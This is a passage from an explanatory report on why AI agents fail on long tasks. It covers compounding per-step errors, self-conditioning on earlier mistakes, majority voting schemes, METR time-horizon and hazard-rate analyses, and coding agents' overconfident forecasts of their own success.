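$$p^{H} = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H\ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the horizon for 50% success is about 0.69/(1 − p). Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon.

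| Step accuracy | Success falls below 80% at step | Success falls below 50% at step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 7 |
| 95% | 5 | 14 |
| 99% | 23 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 224 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,232 | 6,932 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 95.1% adds less than a third of a step to the 50% horizon, the number of steps after which the chance of having made no errors falls to 50%. Raising accuracy from 99.8% to 99.9% adds 347 steps.

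This sensitivity makes forecasting harder. Suppose a developer believes that step accuracy is 99.9% when it is really 99.8%. In a trial of 1,000 steps, the developer would expect one error on average, and the true average is two. But the developer would also put the chance of completing 693 steps at 50% when it is really 25%.

The formula also shows that Qwen3-32B cannot have maintained its first-turn accuracy. A model with a constant per-step accuracy of 99% would not fall below 50% until step 69. To fall below 50% at step 15, it would need a constant per-step accuracy of about 95.5%, or one that starts high and then declines. For example, an error rate that starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point with every step would also produce this result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a model of this kind, in which the error rate rises linearly with the number of steps already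 taken.

### Errors planted in the history

Accuracy could decline because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

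They call this effect self-conditioning. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the number of planted errors rose. The lower scores reflect new errors, because the researchers scored each addition separately and gave credit for adding the right number to a wrong total. This may happen because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation of a list full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

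Self-conditioning cannot explain why half of Qwen3-32B's runs failed within 15 turns, though. A run counted as failed at its first error, and before then its history contained no errors that could lead to more. Self-conditioning only matters when an agent can still recover from a mistake, because it makes further mistakes more likely during the recovery.

Ordinary agent tasks are often of that kind. Sinha and colleagues read another team's annotated failures and judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. They admit these judgements are subjective.

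### Models that reason first

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in this mode at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their training rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The researchers also deleted the working from earlier turns, which may have reduced the influence of those turns on later answers. Asking other models to reason step by step did not prevent the effect, and Gemma3 models still got worse when the planted history included faulty working.

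Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps under the horizon formula. This rate covers only the errors left in the final answer, because a model that reasons can correct some of its mistakes along the way.

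Newer models have since replaced all of these, and *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports results for current ones on long command-line tasks divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached, and 47% of its runs passed all six. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest of six models, the figures were 74% and 16%. The sixth powers of 0.88 and 0.74 are 0.46 and 0.16, but this match isn't evidence that the segments are independent. Each segment's pass rate counts only the runs that reached it, so by the chain rule, multiplying the rates gives roughly the share of runs that pass all six even if the segments are dependent.

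How much of its earlier reasoning a model needs depends on the model and the task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. When the researchers removed its earlier reasoning from the history, its success rate collapsed, whereas the Qwen3 models Sinha tested did well without theirs.

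With the reasoning kept, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, which implies an accuracy of 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, though some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. If we count all 71 as failures, the success rate drops from 62% to 20%, but the implied accuracy per call drops only to 99.2%.

### Errors that stay in the record

An early error can also make later answers wrong without causing any new mistakes, because those answers build on a wrong value. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) separates inherited errors from new ones in a task that also involves sums. In one run of 64 steps, the agent gave 45 wrong answers. In 19 it lacked a number it needed, and in the other 26 it had inherited a wrong result. Accuracy across the task was 16%, compared with a predicted 36% if errors had not spread.

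Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested how persistent such an error is. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed up to 400 records and numbered each one. Serval added 10 to one of the numbers the model had already written, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. In another 20 runs, a reminder of the true count came before every message, and the model returned to the right count within two steps.

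Without interference, the model never miscounted. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. It miscounted in none when a reminder of the true count followed each block. When Serval gave a single reminder after the first error, the count stayed right to the end in only four of 15 runs. Serval's own software supplied the true count in these tests. An agent at work would need its own trustworthy source, such as a program that keeps the count.

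Serval's model is small, but larger ones have a related weakness. In *When Context Changes* (2026), frontier reasoning models without tools often failed to work out a system's current state from the rules and a long, complete list of operations. They did far better when given the current state directly.

Earlier errors can distort a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that seven open models tended to repeat wrong answers already in a conversation, and did so more as those answers accumulated. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, even incorrect ones. If agents behave the same way, their confidence in each step will be least reliable after something has gone wrong.

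### The first move

The horizon formula gives every step the same risk. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied a task in which the first step matters far more than the rest. An agent answers a question by following links through a network of facts, starting from a person or place named in the question. The researchers made sure the network contained a route to the answer and identified "traps", first moves that look promising but lead to a region with a much longer route to the answer or none at all.

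An agent that used the small model Llama 3.1 8B and picked the most promising link at each step chose a trap 56% of the time. It made its first error after 1.6 steps on average and then reached the answer in only 5% of cases. When the researchers forced a correct first move, this agent did as well as agents that used more elaborate search. When they forced a trap, every kind of agent failed. Some of that failure is true by definition, because a trap cuts off every route to the answer. The definition doesn't explain why the agent chose traps so often, and looking two steps ahead reduced that rate to 24%.

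The product rule still works when steps carry different risks, provided that the calculation uses each step's own probability instead of an average. Suppose that the first of 20 independent steps succeeds half the time and each of the others succeeds 99% of the time. The chance of completing the plan is 41%, but raising the average step accuracy of 96.6% to the power 20 gives 50%. Averaging over independent steps of unequal difficulty always makes the forecast too high. Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes it too low, as the booking sites showed.

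An average step reliability can be a misleading guide to success on longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a mean step reliability of 0.61 across nine models and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61 to the power 8 is about 2%. A mixture of strong and weak models could explain the gap. If half the models never erred and the other half got 22% of steps right, the average would be 0.61 and about half of all eight-step runs would succeed. The projections therefore cannot rest on the average alone. They are also a poor guide to current agents, because the study covers small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

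### Voting on a million moves

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that wrote out all the moves by themselves usually solved puzzles with five or six disks but failed on larger ones. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that such failures fit a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning.

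MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, makes a separate call to a model for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. Because no call includes a long history, the model has no earlier mistakes to imitate. A wrong position would still ruin everything after it, so MAKER samples several answers for each move and accepts one only when it leads every other answer by a set margin of k votes.

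Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The chance that the right answer wins, and the chance of a perfect run of s moves, are

$$P(\text{move}) = \frac{p^{k}}{p^{k}+(1-p)^{k}} \qquad\qquad P(\text{run}) = P(\text{move})^{s}$$

If p is 99% and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, and the 20-disk puzzle succeeds 34% of the time. If k is 4, it succeeds 99% of the time. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the number of moves the system can handle by roughly p/(1 − p), which is 99 here, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the plan's length.

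If one call costs c, the expected cost of the whole run is about

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c\,s\,k}{2p-1}$$

The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect million-move run, calculated from these formulas.

| Error rate per vote | Required lead k | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

Having each call make several moves would be much more expensive. Two answers count as the same vote only if all their moves match, so with m moves per call the cost rises by a further factor of 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy per move, this factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

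MAKER's developers first estimated error rates on a sample of moves. They then chose gpt-4.1-mini, an inexpensive model without a reasoning mode, and a lead of three. They chained the estimated error rates over a million steps and calculated that this setup had at least a 95% chance of success. The run finished without an error, which is consistent with their estimate, but one success is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate.

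Few plans allow such a forecast. The developers supplied the strategy in the prompt, so they knew the correct move at every step they sampled and could measure the error rate directly. Each position also had only one correct next move. When an agent has to choose a suitable flight, several answers may be acceptable, and agreement between votes may reflect only a shared preference.

### When the votes share an error

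Voting also works only if errors differ from one sample to the next. When gpt-4.1-mini was run twice on 10,000 Hanoi moves, it got no move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. The developers reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since a long answer about a simple move is usually a sign of faulty reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

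On other tasks, some errors persist despite majority voting. Voting barely helped Gemma3 on the running sum. In the MD5 experiment, it corrected arithmetic slips, but seven long runs all skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds. That mistake came from the model that directed the process, which did not take part in the voting.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places. They again supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each move. GPT-5.2 solved these shares of the puzzles:

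| Pieces per side | Moves | No voting | Voting, lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model almost always solved the puzzle with 16 pieces per side but never solved the shorter one with 15. The outcome depended on a few hard moves, some of which the model got wrong more than half the time. On such moves, more voting makes the result worse. If the right answer gets only 40% of the votes and a single rival gets the rest, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it only 2% of the time. If a 255-move puzzle had one such move and the model got every other move right, average step accuracy would be 99.8%, and a developer who tested a random sample of moves would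 probably miss the problem.

LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's own method, has the model write out the next eight moves, so that a bad move may lead to a visible contradiction. It combines forecasts from the current position and the one before it, and votes on the move they have in common. To save money, it does this only when its quick initial answers disagree, so it accepts a wrong move if those answers all agree on it.

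Such false agreement may be more common in models that reason. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independently sampled wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. An agent that uses agreement between its samples to measure confidence could therefore assign high confidence to a step it consistently gets wrong.

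## METR's task-length data: does the risk of failure stay constant?

In the running sum and the Towers of Hanoi, the steps are all alike and easy to count. Most software work doesn't divide into such steps, so METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of human work, the product rule implies that each extra minute cuts its success rate by the same proportion. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next short stretch, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. Since May 2025, researchers have drawn three conclusions from METR's data: that the hazard rate is constant, that it falls as a task goes on, and that nobody can tell which from METR's curve.

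### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds, while another, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts at these tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers estimated themselves. Each agent attempted each task about eight times.

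For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 1 and a horizon of two hours, an agent succeeds at 80% of 30-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

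Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is so wide because METR has few very long tasks and often has only a guess at how long they take people.

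In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR warned on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

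The choice of statistical method and the estimates of how long tasks take people add further uncertainty. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, the horizons of recent models dropped by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Human times also depend on who does the task. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it.

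### The half-life model

Ord fitted a simpler curve to the 2025 data, with a constant hazard rate:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If the risk of failure stays constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The model also predicts horizons for other success rates. For 80%, the same algebra as for the horizon in steps gives

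$$\frac{t}{h} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322$$

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a quarter as long, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise, to the third predicted by a constant risk of failure. But Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. This is weaker evidence against a constant risk than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. METR (2026) explains that an agent that gets better at tasks it seldom solves can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

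People's results departed much further from the model. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, mistakenly halving the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of for each additional hour and a half.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mix people of different ability.

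Ord took the good fit for agents as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time recovered poorly from errors. But agents were already getting better at recovery. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of the 31 failed runs they read, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer o1.

### Curves with a falling hazard

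Nine months later, Ord withdrew the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change of mind to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026. A Weibull curve has one more parameter than the half-life curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard stays constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's original curve, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Every model had a k significantly below 1. Most were near 0.6, so the hazard drops by about a quarter with each doubling of the time. For people, k was about 0.37.

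The table compares three curves for an agent with a two-hour horizon. The last column uses a β of 0.8, which makes the 80% horizon between a fifth and a sixth of the 50% horizon, in line with METR's measurements.

| Task length | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |
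| 20 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |
| 40 hours | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 8% |

The Weibull curve predicts higher success rates than the half-life model on tasks longer than the horizon and lower rates on shorter tasks. The Weibull and METR curves fit the data about equally well, but they differ at the extremes. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve implies, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

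### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

A curve like this can fall even if an agent doesn't get safer as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the next hour |
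|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% | 22% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% | 7% |

The apparent risk drops from 22% an hour to 7%, although the true risk stays at 7% for easy tasks and 50% for hard ones. As with the good and bad booking sites, an agent that has not failed after eight hours almost certainly has an easy task. A researcher who saw only the column for all tasks would fit a Weibull curve with k below 1 and might conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works.

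Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that whenever β is 1 or less, meaning the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks produces exactly the same curve as METR's. A mixture of tasks with rising hazards can also produce it. More data of the same kind would let METR measure the curve more precisely, but would not show which mixture produced it.

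### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice can separate these explanations. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 87% of the time if the task is easy and 25% of the time if it is hard, or 56% on average. A single run of a two-hour task also succeeds 56% of the time, because with a constant hazard an agent faces the same total risk in two one-hour runs as in one two-hour run.

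If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so one two-hour run is riskier than two one-hour runs. A single task with the same chance of success as a pair of equal shorter tasks is then less than twice as long as each of them, whereas if the hazard falls, it is more than twice as long. For a Weibull hazard with shape parameter k, the single task is 2^(1/k) times as long as each shorter one.

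METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones half the time, a single run succeeded 50% of the time, and two runs of the same task both succeeded 42% of the time. On METR's curve with a β of 1, single runs would succeed 42% of the time on tasks 1.4 times as long. With a constant hazard, the tasks would have to be twice as long for success to fall that far, so this rough calculation suggests a rising hazard.

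Zhao made this comparison properly on METR's two public data releases. The table shows the results for the five models in the first release with horizons of at least 100 minutes, with Zhao's estimates converted to length ratios.

| Model | Length ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15–1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13–1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09–1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12–1.73 |
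| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02–1.52 |

All five intervals are below 2. Zhao also tried hundreds of combinations of models, tasks and weightings across both releases, and no formal test produced an interval entirely above 2, which would indicate a clearly falling hazard. These results don't rule out a falling hazard. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who used the same data to calculate the task length at which four runs have an even chance of all succeeding. On average, this length was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas with a constant hazard it would be four times shorter.

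The second release gave less consistent results. When Zhao used all the tasks, nine of the ten leading models had intervals below 2. None did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed on real people, or only those with estimated times, though just six models had enough data for the latter test. Smaller samples make the intervals wider, but the estimates also changed: among all the models Zhao could analyze, the median ratio was about 1.6 with all tasks, 1.7 with those timed on people and almost exactly 2 with estimated times. Combining two different sets of tasks may therefore have created part of the apparent rise. The releases also share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

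Zhao's conclusions depend on several assumptions that nobody can confirm from these data:

- Repeated runs of a task are independent. If a server fault makes several runs fail together, the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao reduced this problem in the table above by comparing only runs that METR had started at different times.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and METR's choice of which tasks to repeat did not distort it.
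- METR's curve has the right shape.
- A two-hour task is like the first two hours of a four-hour task. Without this assumption, the results describe how tasks of different lengths compare, and not what happens during a task.

The last assumption is the least plausible. METR's eight-hour programming task requires different work from identifying a shell script 9,600 times. Some of the estimates are also hard to believe if taken literally. If an agent completes the first half of a task in 80% of runs, a constant hazard implies that it would complete the whole task in 64% of runs. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 implies 33%, and the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max implies 2%. Self-conditioning could make the hazard rise, but probably not that steeply. A more likely explanation is that long tasks are more often of a kind the agent can't do at all.

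Other evidence also suggests that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty increases steadily with length outside that range. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

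### Success by kind of task

Results from real work also vary widely at similar lengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Length made a smaller difference:

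| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long, so the half-life model predicts that their success rate is the square of the shorter band's. This gives 21% for October, well below the actual 35%, and 5% for March, compared with an actual 13%. A mixture of easy and hard work would produce this pattern even if the hazard were constant within every task. But the different kinds of work may also differ in length, so we can't completely separate the effect of length from the effect of the kind of work.

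A wide mixture also makes high success rates much harder to reach. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that the trend badly overstates what agents can do in practice. But 12 minutes is about what we would expect from OpenAI's two October success rates, since a Weibull curve through them has an 80% horizon of 10 minutes and a 50% horizon of about two hours. An agent can finish half of its two-hour tasks and still be too unreliable for 15-minute ones, if nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard for it.

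METR's own tests also show that the kind of work matters. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

### Forecasting a plan longer than any tested

Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon, and its developer has tested it on tasks of up to eight hours and now wants to give it a 40-hour project. The Weibull curve predicts a 1.5% chance of success, and METR's curve predicts 8%. At eight hours, the two curves are less than five percentage points apart, so the developer would need more than 300 eight-hour tasks to tell which one is right. METR's second release had 31 tasks at least that long.

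Even the correct curve would give only a base rate for projects of that length. That base rate would be the right forecast for a project drawn at random from tasks like METR's, but a developer usually knows what kind of work the project involves, and the success rate for that kind of work may be more informative. The curve also applies to a project's total length only if the project is one connected piece of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because agents can solve them in parallel and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

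Forecasts made during a run depend more directly on the mix of easy and hard tasks. In the earlier example, an agent starting an eight-hour task has a 29% chance of success. If the first four hours go well, the task is probably easy, and the agent's chance of finishing rises to 70%. If every task had the same constant hazard, success in the first half would not change the odds for the second, and an agent with a 29% chance at the start would have only a 54% chance at the halfway point. An agent therefore can't give a good forecast for the whole plan halfway through unless it knows how much its tasks differ in difficulty.

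Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several points. Sinha's running sum already works this way, but each METR task has only one length. If an agent completes the first quarter of a plan correctly in 90% of runs and the hazard is constant, it should complete the first half in 81% of runs and the whole plan in 66%. If it completes the first half in only 70%, the hazard is rising, and a Weibull curve through both results gives a 30% chance of completing the whole plan.

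This method takes many runs, about 250 to measure a success rate near 80% to within five percentage points. It also fails if the second half of the plan contains a difficult step unlike anything in the first half, as some of the Checkers Jumping puzzles did. And someone has to judge whether half-finished work is still on course, which is easy for a running total but much harder for a half-written program.

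## Coding agents asked for their chance of success

Testing half-finished work takes many runs, so a developer may instead ask a model how likely it is to succeed. Two studies did this with coding tasks that automated tests could mark as solved or failed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models for forecasts before, during and after the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also let models bet money on their forecasts. Both studies found that forecasts for whole tasks were too high, but their results differ on how confidence changes during a run.

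### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent must change an existing program, typically across several files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks.

The forecasts came from a separate agent running on the same model as the agent doing the work. Before the work, this assessor got the task description and could read the program but not run it. During the work, it judged the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). The table shows the average forecasts.

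| When the assessor forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Forecasts made after the work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. They were also little help in telling successful runs from failed ones. The AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

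A developer who knew each model's success rate could have predicted outcomes better from that rate than from the assessor's reviews of finished patches. The reviews had Brier scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36 for the three models, where lower is better. Predicting the model's actual success rate for every run would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

Forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after it, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, even though the assessor had less information. The differences are not statistically significant. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. One case shows how a finished patch could mislead the assessor. Before the agent tried to add a dark-mode option to a web browser, the assessor gave it a 45% chance of success,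 because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in another company's code. After reading a tidy patch, the assessor gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

A bias towards their own work doesn't explain the models' optimism. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those did succeed more often in the full set, but both overestimated the chance of success for either model's patches.

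### Lower forecasts and better forecasts

Under the bug-hunting prompt, the assessor had to look for problems in the patch, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving a probability. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue return a new kind of book identifier, and its one-line patch failed. In a normal review, the assessor approved the patch with 85% confidence. In the bug-hunting review, the assessor noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance of success.

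Bug-hunting improved calibration for all three models and raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. However, when most patches fail, any prompt that lowers forecasts will improve calibration, even if it doesn't help the model tell working patches from failing ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the bug-hunting prompt lowered forecasts for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

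| Model | ECE, normal review | ECE, bug-hunting | Forecast cut, working patches | Forecast cut, failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 8 points | 16 points |

The prompt lowered GPT's forecasts by about the same amount for failed and successful patches, and its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's forecasts more for failed patches, and their AUROCs rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and from 0.55 to 0.64, respectively. This suggests that looking for bugs gave these two models real information about which patches had failed, but the difference between the reductions for failed and successful patches isn't statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and p = 0.09 for Claude).

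If all a prompt does is lower the numbers, a developer can do that more cheaply with arithmetic. The usual tool is Platt scaling, which converts a stated forecast x into

$$\text{adjusted forecast} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

The developer chooses a and b to fit a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Platt scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as a is positive. It reduced the ECE of GPT's normal reviews to 0.01, far better than the 0.30 from bug-hunting.

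The ECE of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because forecasting the base rate of 35% for every task would give an ECE of 0. With an AUROC of 0.58, the adjusted forecasts can hardly stray far from that rate. The ECE would probably be higher on new tasks. Even if GPT's true success rate were exactly 35%, its rate in a new set of 100 tasks would typically differ from that by four or five points. Platt scaling also needs a record of past outcomes, whereas a bug-hunting prompt works from the first task.

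Combining the forecasts made before and after the work also involves a trade-off between calibration and ranking. Taking the lower of the two reduced the ECE to 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, from 0.42 and 0.37 for the normal review alone. Taking the higher gave those models their best AUROCs, 0.68 and 0.65, but also their worst calibration. A developer would therefore use the higher forecast to decide which patches a person should check first and the lower one to get a believable percentage. With so few tasks, though, the ranking advantage could easily be luck.

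### One-dollar contracts

Barkan and colleagues began with short tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming problems. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each problem, then had them attempt it separately. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Every model was still too optimistic, though most were better than chance at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and stronger Claude models were less overconfident and ranked problems better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

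They then tested whether models act on these forecasts. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming problem. It could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. Half the problems were ones every model had solved, and half were ones every model had failed. Accepting or declining every contract therefore earned nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per contract. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems.

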